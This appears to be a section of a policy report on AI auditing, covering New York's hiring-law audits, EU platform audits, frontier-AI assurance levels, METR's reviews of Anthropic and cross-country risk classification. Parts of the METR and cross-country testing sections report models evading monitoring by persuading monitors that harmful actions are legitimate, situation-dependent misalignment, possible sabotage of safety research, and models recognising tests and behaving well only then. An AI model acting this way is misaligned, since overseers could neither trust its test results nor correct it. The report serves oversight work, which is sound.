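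Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for every audit that gave enough information. In the worst case, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. They accept that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. If the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, 28% of the ratios could have been below 0.8, which is still enough to make a reported pass unreliable. One auditor passed tools even though it lacked data on most applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which that firm had given a failing result.

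### The comptroller checks the city

The New York State Comptroller, the state's financial watchdog, reviewed New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law up to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that city officials found one problem in 32 companies' audits, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The city officials had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

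The complaints system worked badly too. When the comptroller's staff called the city's hotline to complain about hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached the right department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer. They work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and so benefits if employers expect stricter enforcement.

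All 32 companies had already published audits, so the city had been checking the employers most likely to comply. The city told the comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. This is weak reassurance, since the law makes non-compliance hard to detect and most of the test complaints were misdirected.

The city fully accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. It agreed to handle complaints better, consult technical experts and ask for demonstrations of tools. However, it declined to research why it received so few complaints or to create a process for finding violators no one had complained about, so it did little about missing audits.

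Enforcement may be getting tougher. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has a new commissioner, more staff and a data analysis division, and that automated decisions are among its priorities. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools.

### Audits of the largest online platforms

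The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) avoids New York's scope problem. The European Commission names which platforms and search engines must follow the strictest rules, generally those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each must pay for an independent audit every year and publish the report. The auditor checks how well the company has met its legal duties, including the duty to reduce "systemic risks" such as the spread of illegal content.

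The first 19 companies published their reports in late 2024. Compact's *From regulation to reality*, an article by staff of the accounting firm KPMG, reports that 18 of them received a negative overall result. The results seem harsh for auditors hired by the platforms because a single failed duty is enough for a negative result under the audit rules. A platform that was late with one document could receive the same overall result as one that had ignored its users' complaints for a year, so the findings on individual duties are more useful.

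The first audits under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) depended heavily on the auditor. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025), which reviews most of the reports, criticises auditors for omitting matters they should have covered and for being reluctant to interpret the law. It finds their work on systemic risks especially weak for recommender systems, the software that chooses what each user sees. *Beyond Self-Reporting*, a legal study of all 19 reports, also finds significant difficulties in how auditors verified platforms' disclosures.

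Some audits used benchmarks that the platforms had written. The DSA requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against systemic risks, but doesn't say how much risk may remain. If a platform sets itself a target of reviewing 90% of reported posts within a week, an auditor can easily check whether it met the target. Deciding whether a week is fast enough means interpreting the law, and a cautious auditor may prefer to leave that to the Commission or the courts.

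X's auditor, FTI Consulting, was more willing to criticise, and gave unfavourable findings even on some duties that the Commission was already investigating. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) reports that X then replaced FTI with another firm, BDO, and argues that X did this instead of working to carry out FTI's recommendations.

Companies also change auditors for ordinary reasons such as price, but other audit firms will have noticed that the most critical auditor lost its client. The DSA bars fees that depend on the audit's result and limits how long a firm can audit the same platform. These rules address auditors who grow too close to the companies they audit, but they don't stop a platform from replacing a critical auditor after a year.

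### Conditions for a useful audit

An audit is more useful if the law defines who must be audited and what counts as passing, and if the auditor has access to the evidence and does not depend on the company for future work. Publishing the result lets others check it, and a penalty gives companies a reason to take part honestly. The table shows which of these conditions the two audit laws and internal control under the AI Act meet.

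| Condition | New York's hiring law | Digital Services Act | AI Act, internal control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defined scope | The employer decides whether its tool is covered | The Commission names the platforms | The provider classifies its system; authorities can overrule it |
| Pass criterion | None | Legal duties, sometimes with the platform's own benchmarks | Legal requirements; most of the standards are unfinished |
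| Access | Depends on what the employer and software vendor provide | The law guarantees access to data and premises | Full, because the provider checks itself |
| Independence from the payer | The auditor may have no financial stake, but the client pays | The platform chooses and pays the auditor | None |
| Publication | A summary on the employer's website | The report, with some redactions | A database entry; the technical file is private |
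| Maximum penalty | $1,500 per violation per day | 6% of worldwide turnover | Generally €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

The first condition is scope, because a company that can leave the scheme never has to meet the others. The AI Act handles scope better than New York's law. It classes systems as high-risk mainly by their purpose, so a recruitment tool that ranks applicants is high-risk however much weight an employer gives the ranking. A provider that claims an exemption must still register the system, so inspectors can find it.

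A large maximum fine deters less if inspections are rare. If an authority inspects one provider in a hundred each year and fines every inspected provider that breaks the rules €15 million, a provider that breaks them faces an expected fine of €150,000 a year. Careful compliance could easily cost more. Authorities could raise the expected fine without changing the law by inspecting more often.

A pass criterion helps auditors reach the same answer, but companies will aim for it. Wright and colleagues note that employers and software developers have a strong incentive to reach the four-fifths threshold, an impact ratio of 0.8. A tool with a ratio of 0.81 is hardly fairer than one with 0.79, and a developer might make up the difference by adjusting the data. Auditors should therefore publish the underlying numbers and the method as well as the verdict.

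An auditor's access depends partly on choices the company made before the audit. New York employers usually rent their software, and neither they nor their auditors can normally inspect the vendor's code and training data. Verma and colleagues add that many AI developers treat documentation as optional, which leaves auditors with little to examine. The AI Act's requirements for files and logs could give a later investigator a record to work from, even when the provider checks itself.

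Governments could make auditors more independent by assigning them to companies, or by requiring companies to keep the same auditor for several years unless a regulator agrees to a change. Assignment would work better once there are more qualified firms to choose from. Longer appointments are simpler and would have made it harder for X to replace FTI, but they would also make bad auditors harder to replace.

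Publication is the easiest condition to meet. The platforms' reports come out at about the same time each year, which makes them easy to compare. By January 2026, about two months after the second round, KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) had compared the results of 21 platforms and two search engines. By contrast, researchers in New York needed more than a year to find 44 reports.

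The International Panel on the Information Environment, a scientific body based in Zurich, has proposed a global framework for auditing AI. Countries could probably agree on common report formats, definitions of measures and rules on missing data even if they disagree about which systems are high-risk. They would find it harder to adopt the same penalties or to give foreign auditors access to companies' models.

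They could also copy the comptroller, whose staff rechecked 32 audits that officials had already examined and counted the problems the officials had missed. A government considering relying on another country's assessments could ask to recheck a random sample. The sample should include companies that say they don't need an assessment, since New York's officials never looked at those.

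## Audits of the companies that build the most capable models

New York's bias auditors work mostly with data that employers and software vendors give them, and they might not notice if it were false. That weakness would be far more serious if two governments had promised each other to stop companies from building a certain kind of model, because each government would need auditors who could catch a company lying.

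*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale for how far an audit can do this. It covers developers of frontier AI, defined as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. Several of the 48 authors work for organisations that assess AI companies, so they stand to gain from more audits, but they are frank about what audits miss.

### Four levels of assurance

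The scale has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At higher levels, the auditor sees more, takes less on trust and can be more certain of the conclusion. The level does not measure how safe the company is, so an AAL-3 audit could establish with great confidence that a company's safeguards are very poor.

| Level | Access | Scope | Duration | Confidence | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Testing over the internet, with some safeguards switched off; a few internal documents and interviews | One system | Weeks to a few months | No glaring problems, if the company told the truth | $300,000 to $600,000 |
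| AAL-2, moderate | Some access to models' inner workings; samples of training logs; computing and decision records; staff in several departments | One or more systems, and company practices | Months | Finds carelessness and cherry-picked results, but not sustained concealment | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Full access to all models and training data; power to examine any decision | The whole company | Several years, with continuous monitoring | Finds most concealment, but not the most sophisticated | Several million dollars a year |
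| AAL-4, very high | Also the chips, tamper-evident logs and inspections at short notice | The whole company, including its hardware | Continuous | Holds even if a well-funded company is trying to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

Suppose a company says that its best model can't plan a cyberattack, and that it has trained nothing more capable. An AAL-1 auditor can spend three weeks testing the first claim but has to take the second on trust. At AAL-2, the auditor can rerun some of the company's own tests and check that customers are using the same model the auditor tested. But the auditor would still miss a secret model if they happened not to sample its logs.

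An AAL-3 auditor tracks how the company uses its computers and asks about any large unexplained job. The company could still hide such a job by tampering with the monitoring equipment. At AAL-4, several independent teams would also check the equipment, take sample chips apart and offer rewards to employees who report undeclared computing.

Brundage and colleagues call AAL-4 "treaty-grade" and suggest that the United States and China might need it to verify an agreement on basic safety standards. For now, they recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for every frontier developer and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones.

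### Why the auditor looks at the whole company

A conformity assessment under the EU's AI Act examines a particular system. Brundage and colleagues think this is too narrow for a frontier developer, because an auditor can assess the system correctly and still misjudge the company.

A developer has many models at once, and the public chatbot may behave better than the others. The company's researchers may use a stronger version that has fewer safeguards and is allowed to change the company's code. The company may also relax a filter or give the chatbot a new tool the week after the audit. Even if the chatbot is well protected, a thief who copies the model's *weights*, the numbers that make up the model, can run it without the filters. According to Brundage and colleagues, thieves have stolen research secrets from at least two frontier companies.

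They therefore want auditors to examine the company's computing hardware and decision-making as well as its models. For instance, an auditor would ask who can stop a release and whether that person has ever done so.

In February 2026, METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, began a first attempt to examine several companies from the inside. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, the models' unedited reasoning, and confidential information about how staff used and monitored AI agents. The tests included eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure (METR, 2026). An auditor who examined only products on sale would have seen none of this.

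### How far away AAL-4 is

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-2 would be feasible by the middle of the year. They said AAL-3 might be feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if significant investment began soon.

The hardest problem is showing that nothing is missing from a company's computing records. Suppose a company's chips perform 1.25 × 10²⁷ operations in a year. Even if an auditor accounts for 98% of them, the remaining 2% is 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, enough to train two models above the EU's threshold for systemic risk. To rule out even one such model, the auditor would have to account for more than 99% of the operations. Some dangerous acts, such as carrying a model's weights out of the building on a USB stick, leave almost no trace in these records.

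An audit also goes out of date, sometimes within days. Brundage and colleagues want each certificate to state the conditions it depends on and to expire when those conditions change. That requires automatic monitoring, and nobody has yet agreed how large a change should make a certificate expire.

Frontier AI has no generally accepted audit criteria, so auditors mostly check whether a company follows its own policies. A company with a weak policy could therefore pass an AAL-4 audit by following it. Brundage and colleagues want a body to accredit auditors, inspect their work and set standards for it, as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board does for financial auditors in the United States. They suggest that several governments appoint the new body's board members, so that no single country controls it.

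### What governments ask of developers

The EU comes closest to requiring outside checks. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter promise to have independent evaluators test models with systemic risk, in addition to doing their own testing. A developer can skip the outside test if the model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already been through the process, or if it searched properly and could not find a qualified evaluator. The second exception is sensible while evaluators are scarce, but gives developers little reason to help train more of them.

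California's law on frontier models, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework that describes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also report how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer could probably comply by reporting that it used none. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, takes a similar approach, and neither state requires an audit.

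The federal government has relied on promises. On 29 September 2026, six companies accepted a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* lists them as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX). The commitment's four points include internal controls on models' capabilities and behaviour, independent outside assessment, and a board committee to review progress. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but the government announced no means of enforcing it.

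The companies agreed dates in December, as Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

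These pledges are voluntary too, and none sets a deadline for finishing the audit. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract for an audit that takes two years. The standards that the auditor might check are not due until a month after that deadline. The deadlines would mean more if companies also had to state the assurance level they were paying for.

### METR's review of Anthropic

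Anthropic had already asked METR to review several of its assessments. Brundage and colleagues count METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) among the first AAL-1 audits. Later reviews give a good idea of what outsiders can and can't establish.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, deals partly with *misalignment*, which means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic argues that its models probably can't do much harm unnoticed, that the misalignment it knows about is unlikely to cause great harm, and that severe misalignment affecting everything a model does is very unlikely to have escaped notice. Misalignment that appears only in particular situations is harder to find, but Anthropic expects little harm from it and thinks its safeguards would probably catch the worst of it. The report concludes that the risk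 of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of 15 July 2026.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR did not change its conclusions after Anthropic read them.

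The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that METR agreed the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. METR gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. The finding could therefore stop being true when Anthropic builds a more capable model.

METR could not rule out that Anthropic's methods would miss a higher risk. Anthropic had used a benchmark to estimate whether its models could evade the company's monitoring. METR considered the benchmark a poor substitute for testing the monitoring itself, partly because it left out some ways of evading detection, such as persuading a monitor that a harmful action is legitimate. Models did this in later incidents. At least one incident also fitted the kind of situation-dependent misalignment that Anthropic had argued was unlikely,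 which weakened the wider argument.

METR also read confidential accounts in the internal report of past worrying behaviour and how the monitoring had responded. After reading them, METR thought the monitoring was weaker, and the risk of models sabotaging safety research greater, than the public version suggested. It urged Anthropic to publish four of the redacted items and to have people attack the monitoring system from end to end.

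I think this audit was useful but limited. METR found a weak step in the argument and told the public that the confidential evidence looked worse than the published evidence. But METR was reviewing a document that Anthropic had written, so it probably would not have known if the company had left out an incident.

Earlier reviews had found more basic mistakes. In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of the evidence was a survey of staff who used the model. METR found that the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone, but accepted it because of its own tests and other later evidence.

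METR (2026) had only ten business days to test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. The EU code gives at least 20 business days as an example of adequate time for most evaluations. METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks and an interview, and Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved it.

### Deeper access and its price

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. 春夏冬 reports that six METR staff received company computers, desks and roughly the access that Anthropic's own risk team has. They can't see customer data or legally privileged material, and they normally can't see the design of the models. Anthropic can't stop METR from publishing, but it can remove certain kinds of information and has the final say on what falls into those categories.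 METR may tell readers what access it had.

This goes beyond AAL-1. Long-term access from inside the company resembles AAL-3, but an AAL-3 auditor could examine anything and would not be working at the company's discretion.

METR's next assessment drew on much more evidence and was more critical. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated AI research.

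The public could see little of the evidence for this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say what kinds of evidence were missing. It also acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

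Deeper access gave METR better grounds for its conclusions, but it left readers more dependent on METR's judgement. An American investor might accept that dependence, but a Chinese official would have to take an American non-profit's word about confidential evidence from an American company.

Some American critics don't trust the arrangement either. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

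METR's reviews were unflattering, which is some evidence that it can be independent in practice. The point about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank can't remove its examiners. A law could protect METR or another auditor from removal in the same way.

### Whether two countries would get the same result

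Even with equally good access, governments that tested the same model might disagree about what it can do. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a since-renamed group of government bodies, ran three joint exercises in its first year to find out how to make such tests comparable.

In the first exercise, in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They assessed its academic knowledge, its abilities in different languages and how often it made claims that a supplied text did not support. This was a pilot, meant mainly to expose problems with the testing methods.

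Singapore led the second, larger exercise in early 2025, with Japan, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and Britain. They gave two openly available models more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages, including English, Kiswahili and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get round the models' safeguards. People and an AI model both judged the answers.

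The safeguards held up better in some languages than in others, and the difference depended on the type of harm. The AI judge's reliability, measured against human reviewers, also varied. The participants concluded that they needed translations suited to each culture, better-tested instructions for the AI judge and clearer guidelines for the human reviewers. A Kenyan and a British tester could therefore reach different verdicts on the same model and both be right for their own language.

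The third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cyberattacks. It was meant to improve methods rather than measure the models, so we can't use it to estimate how often two institutes would put a model in the same class.

Even identical methods would produce some disagreement by chance. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of completing each task, and two institutes each give it 100 independent tasks. Their scores will differ by ten percentage points or more about one time in six. If the threshold were 50%, one institute could easily score the model above it and the other below it. The institutes could use more tasks, or agree in advance to do more testing when a score falls near the threshold. Product-testing laboratories compare their results on identical samples for the same reason, and AI institutes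 could regularly do this with a model whose abilities they already know well.

Agreement between institutes would not prove that their findings were correct, however. Tests often look different from ordinary work, and a capable model may recognise them. Suppose a model breaks its rules in 2% of real tasks, but recognises nine out of ten tests and behaves perfectly in those. In 1,000 tests, it would break the rules about twice instead of 20 times. A second country that repeated the tests would find about the same misleadingly low rate.

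In its August report, Anthropic lists as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. Testers can make their tests more like real work, compare the results with records of actual use, and look inside the model for signs that it recognises a test. The last two methods require access at about AAL-2 or above. A government that can only send questions to a foreign model over the internet will find it hard to tell whether the model behaves well in general or only during tests.

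### Secrets, security and cost

Developers worry that auditors will leak their methods, especially if the same auditors work for their competitors. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already show secrets to financial auditors and possible buyers. During a merger, for example, a separate "clean team" may study confidential data and keep it from colleagues who could exploit it. Anthropic similarly separates its six METR evaluators from the rest of METR's staff.

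It also withholds the design of its models, reasoning that this information is valuable to competitors and seldom relevant to risk. It says it will make exceptions when the design matters. That is a reasonable compromise for now, but an auditor who hasn't seen the design may not know when to ask for an exception.

Security is a stronger objection, since giving more people access to a model's weights gives spies more people to bribe or hack. Auditors can avoid some of this risk by running their tests in a secure environment without copying the weights. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried a system that protects both the model and the test questions, but only with small models that were not in commercial use. Companies may also one day use *zero-knowledge proofs* to prove statements about secret data without revealing the data, but these still take too much computation for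 frontier models.

Audits between rival states are harder still, because export controls may forbid a company to show some information to foreign nationals. Brundage and colleagues suggest a *data diode*, a device that lets information out of a data centre but not in. It could send an agreed signal that the computers were still running an approved model rather than training a new one. A foreign government would learn only that fact and could not use the connection to interfere. The government would still need to trust the device, so both sides would want to inspect its design.

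Cost is a weaker objection for the leading companies. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that even their highest levels of audit would cost a company only several million dollars a year. 春夏冬 reports that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion on evaluation and related work over five years, an average of at least $200 million a year. Audits would be a greater financial burden for smaller developers, and if only careful companies paid for them, less careful competitors would gain an advantage. Brundage and colleagues therefore want audits to become universal, and suggest that governments start by requiring them from companies that sell AI for sensitive uses such as health care and defence.

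The source of an audit's funding may matter more than the amount. Anthropic is funding Accenture's work directly, although it would prefer the money to come from a pooled fund or a government, neither of which is available yet. METR plans to pay for some of its own work inside Anthropic, which protects its independence but limits how many companies it can afford to examine. Brundage and colleagues would not allow a company to pay its auditor at all at AAL-3, so governments that want audits at that level will have to find the money elsewhere.

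## What happens when countries class the same system differently

An auditor checks an AI system against the duties that come with its risk class. If two countries put the same system in different classes, two equally good auditors will check different things, and officials in one country may find little use for the other country's audit report.

Countries may reach different answers about the same system because they have different rules, read the same rule differently, or read it the same way but enforce it unequally.

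### One CV-screening tool in five places

Suppose a company sells a tool that reads CVs, scores each applicant and gives employers a ranked list. The table shows how five jurisdictions' AI laws treat the tool as of December 2026.

| Jurisdiction | Class | Main duties | Who assesses the tool | Starting date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | High-risk | Risk management, data quality, documentation, logging, information for employers, human oversight, accuracy and security | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
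| South Korea | High-impact, if the effect on applicants is significant | Risk plan, explanation of results, user protection, human oversight, records, advance notice | The company; outside certification is voluntary | January 2026 |
| Vietnam | Low-risk, or medium-risk if applicants could mistake it for a person | None of the high-risk duties | The provider chooses the class | March 2026; the high-risk list followed in August |
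| Japan | None | None that depend on a class | Nobody | No class-based duties to start |
| Colorado | None, but the law covers tools that materially influence hiring | Advance notice, disclosure after the decision, records, human review | Nobody in advance; the attorney general enforces the law | 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit delays it |

The EU and South Korea agree most closely. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparative table* shows that the Korean law lists employment screening as an example of a judgement that significantly affects a person's rights, so the company would struggle to argue that its tool falls outside the class.

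Vietnam's government published a list of 46 high-risk AI systems in June. The list took effect on 15 August, according to the Ministry of Science and Technology's *Promulgating the List of high-risk artificial intelligence systems* (2026). According to China Briefing's *46 High-Risk AI Systems to Face Enhanced Regulatory Oversight in Vietnam*, it covers six sectors: transport, ethnicity and religion, education, health care, banking and judicial proceedings. Employment is not among them, and the law firm Tilleke & Gibbins explains that only listed systems have the strictest duties. A hiring tool that wrongly rejected thousands of applicants might well fit the law's general definition of high risk but would still need no conformity assessment.

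If the tool also interviewed applicants by chat and they could mistake it for a person, it would be medium-risk. The company would then need to attach a classification document, according to Viet An Law, another law firm. A change to the interface can therefore move the tool up a class in Vietnam, but the EU classes it as high-risk either way.

Colorado no longer has a high-risk class. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) says the new law covers automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions about consumers. A pending challenge by xAI could delay the new law. Seyfarth's *Colorado Enacts Artificial Intelligence Replacement Law* (2026) confirms that the covered decisions include hiring and notes that the state still had to write many of the detailed rules. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado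 repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* explains that the new law drops much of the governance work the old one required and concentrates on notice, record-keeping and human review.

Lawyers describe EU law in almost the same words. Angene (2026), in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, tells employers that AI may be high-risk if it materially influences employment decisions. But in the EU, material influence matters only for the exemption for minor tasks, which this tool cannot use because it profiles applicants. In Colorado, material influence determines whether the law applies at all, so an employer there might argue that the tool is not covered because its recruiters barely look at the scores. The same argument would not change the tool's class in the EU.

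### Which documents the company can reuse

The company would benefit from writing its EU file first, because that file is the largest. South Korea then requires the six items in the table, and Colorado requires four.

By a rough count, the company can start from its EU documents for five of these ten items: Korea's risk plan, oversight arrangements and records, and Colorado's records and human review. For the Korean explanation plan, it can reuse the EU file's description of the training data and of how the tool scores people, but it must add how it will explain results. The user-protection plan and the three notices are new.

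The new items are mostly short. Testing could cost more, even though the company appears to have done it already, because a tool that works well on German and French CVs may work badly on Korean ones. The company can keep its test method, but a careful Korean risk plan would need new results.

Reuse works less well in the other direction. A company that starts in South Korea would have most of what the EU requires on risk management and human oversight, and some of the technical documentation and information for employers. It would have to do most of the work on data quality, logging, accuracy and security from scratch. It would also need an EU quality management system and a signed declaration of conformity.

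The company has little reason to reuse its documents in Vietnam or Japan. A Japanese customer might still ask to see the EU test results, but that would be a commercial request.

### A police camera

The company can satisfy all five sets of rules for its CV tool by doing everything that any of them requires, but this doesn't work when one country bans what another allows.

Police might use a camera system to compare faces in a railway station with a watchlist in real time. The EU bans this, with a few exceptions that it treats as high-risk. Korean law has no bans and lists the use of biometric information for criminal investigations or arrests as a high-impact area, so the system would probably be in the same class as the CV tool.

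Japan's AI law neither bans the police camera nor assigns it a risk class. Vietnam's list of sectors covers judicial proceedings but has no separate entry for policing. Colorado's new law concerns decisions about consumers, so it probably doesn't cover the camera.

No further testing or paperwork would make the ordinary use of this camera legal in the EU. Even a fully accurate Korean certificate could be useless there, except perhaps as evidence about one of the permitted uses. Governments that want to recognise each other's assessments would have to exclude such systems from their agreement or limit it to technical findings, such as how often the camera misidentifies people.

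### How often people read the same rule differently

The EU's AI Act is a good place to look for differences in interpretation, because regulators in 27 countries must apply the same text.

appliedAI (2023), in *Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective*, tried to class 106 business systems under drafts of the Act. The German initiative put 19 of them (18%) in the high-risk class and 44 (42%) in the low-risk class, and thought one might be banned. It could not settle the other 42 (40%). Nine of the ten human resources tools were clearly high-risk, but seven of the ten accounting and finance tools were unclear.

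Some of that doubt has gone. For instance, appliedAI did not know whether a company is acting for the police when it looks for money laundering as the law requires, but the European Commission's draft guidelines have since answered that question. appliedAI Institute's *Risk Classification Database* adds that the 2023 work did not consider the later exemption for minor tasks. The 40% therefore measures how unclear the drafts were, not how often two regulators would disagree about the final law.

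In *Quantitative study about the estimated impact of the AI Act*, Hauer, Krafft and colleagues (2023) worked with computer scientists and lawyers to apply the Act's first draft to a list of German systems. They concluded that it would regulate about 30% of them, but they often could not tell whether a provision applied. They warn that their list was not representative.

In 2026 the appliedAI Institute's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* returned to the question with a much larger sample of 628 German start-ups. Researchers collected descriptions of the start-ups' products and classed each start-up by its riskiest one. They could not class 69 of them (11%), usually because the public description left out something important, such as whether a system that monitors batteries performs a safety function. Of the remaining 559 start-ups, 142 (25%) were high-risk, 147 (26%) had only transparency duties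 and 270 (48%) were low-risk.

Five language models voted on each product, and two human reviewers then checked the result. The models' label matched the final human label for 501 of the 559 start-ups, or 89.6%. This probably overstates the agreement, because the reviewers saw the models' label before choosing their own. In 49 of the 58 disagreements, the models' label was high-risk and the reviewers' was low-risk. On their own, the models would have put 197 start-ups in the high-risk class, 39% more than the reviewers did. Those models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now old, and newer ones may do better.

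The Commission expected 5% to 15% of AI applications to be high-risk, which the institute concludes was too low. But the Commission was counting applications, while the institute was counting start-ups, which had about four products each. If each product had an independent 7% chance of being high-risk, about 25% of start-ups (1 − 0.93⁴) would have at least one such product. Products from the same company are often alike, so the true share of products may be higher than 7%, but it could still be within the Commission's range. To compare the sizes of their high-risk classes, countries would first have to agree on what to count.

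Other tests of language models suggest that some boundaries are clearer than others. In *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026), a system based on a language model sorted descriptions of AI uses into four risk classes. It scored 0.87 for banned uses and 0.85 for high-risk ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and both missed cases and false alarms lower the score. It had more trouble separating limited from minimal risk, where the keywords in a description could change the answer.

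The most direct test of whether people class systems the same way is small. *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues, 2026) asked five AI ethics researchers to class two open-source systems. All five put a CV-ranking tool in the high-risk class. The other system outlines organs in medical scans and predicts facts about the patient's body. Three researchers called it high-risk, one thought it was banned and one could not tell.

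The second system was a deliberately hard case, so the result does not show that experts disagree about half of all systems. But the researchers disagreed about its class even though most of them had accepted every fact they were asked to check about the two systems. The documentation left most of the potentially relevant facts unknown, and more information might have reduced their disagreement.

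People who build AI have trouble with the rules too. In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026) gave 78 employees of a large industrial company a web tool for classing their own systems. Ten of the 11 people in the first group answered a later questionnaire, and five of them felt confident using the tool alone. In the second group, 21 of 67 had difficulty with particular questions. Nine people mentioned the question about whether another EU product law required an outside assessment.

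Schnitzer and colleagues saw how classification mistakes arise, though they did not measure whether two employees would class the same system alike. When they asked about banned practices, several people in the first group thought of ways someone might misuse their system, although the question was about its intended use. Others were misled by the term "safety component", which the AI Act and EU machinery law define differently, so an engineer who knew the older definition could confidently give the wrong answer.

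Clearer definitions would prevent only some of these errors. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that providers and deployers will still have to assess risks themselves when they class their systems.

Even reliable regulators would disagree fairly often. Suppose two regulators must each decide whether a system is high-risk, and each is right nine times out of ten. If their errors are independent, they will both be right or both be wrong in 82% of cases (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Out of 1,000 systems, they would disagree on about 180.

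None of these studies had regulators from different countries class the same systems. This could be done cheaply by giving each authority the same hundred descriptions and asking for a class and a reason for each. The authorities could then discuss the cases they classed differently. The answers would show how much of the disagreement came from the law and how much from missing facts.

### The same reading, enforced differently

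Two regulators may agree that a CV-screening tool is high-risk and still treat its maker differently. The largest fine under the Korean law is 30 million won, or about $21,000. The EU's maximum for most breaches of the high-risk duties is at least €15 million, more than 700 times as much. Japan's AI law has no fines, and officials can only publicise a company's bad conduct.

A purely self-interested company might spend €200,000 to avoid the European fine but not to avoid the Korean one. A foreign official who saw only that Europe and Korea both required risk plans would therefore know little about how carefully companies write them.

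Enforcement could also vary inside the EU. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects national authorities to follow the Commission's non-binding guidelines. The appliedAI Institute warns that separate authorities could reach conflicting interpretations, and recommends that even the German states coordinate their interpretations. The high-risk duties have not started, so there are no enforcement records to compare yet. The best evidence comes from New York, where state officials rechecked hiring-tool audits and found many problems that the city had missed.

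### The harms that critics expect

The most common complaint is that companies pay for the same work several times. Wasi and colleagues argue that conflicting classes lead to duplicate assessments and that small firms suffer most. Their argument is plausible, and the CV tool shows that at least some documents need rewriting, but Wasi and colleagues do not measure the cost.

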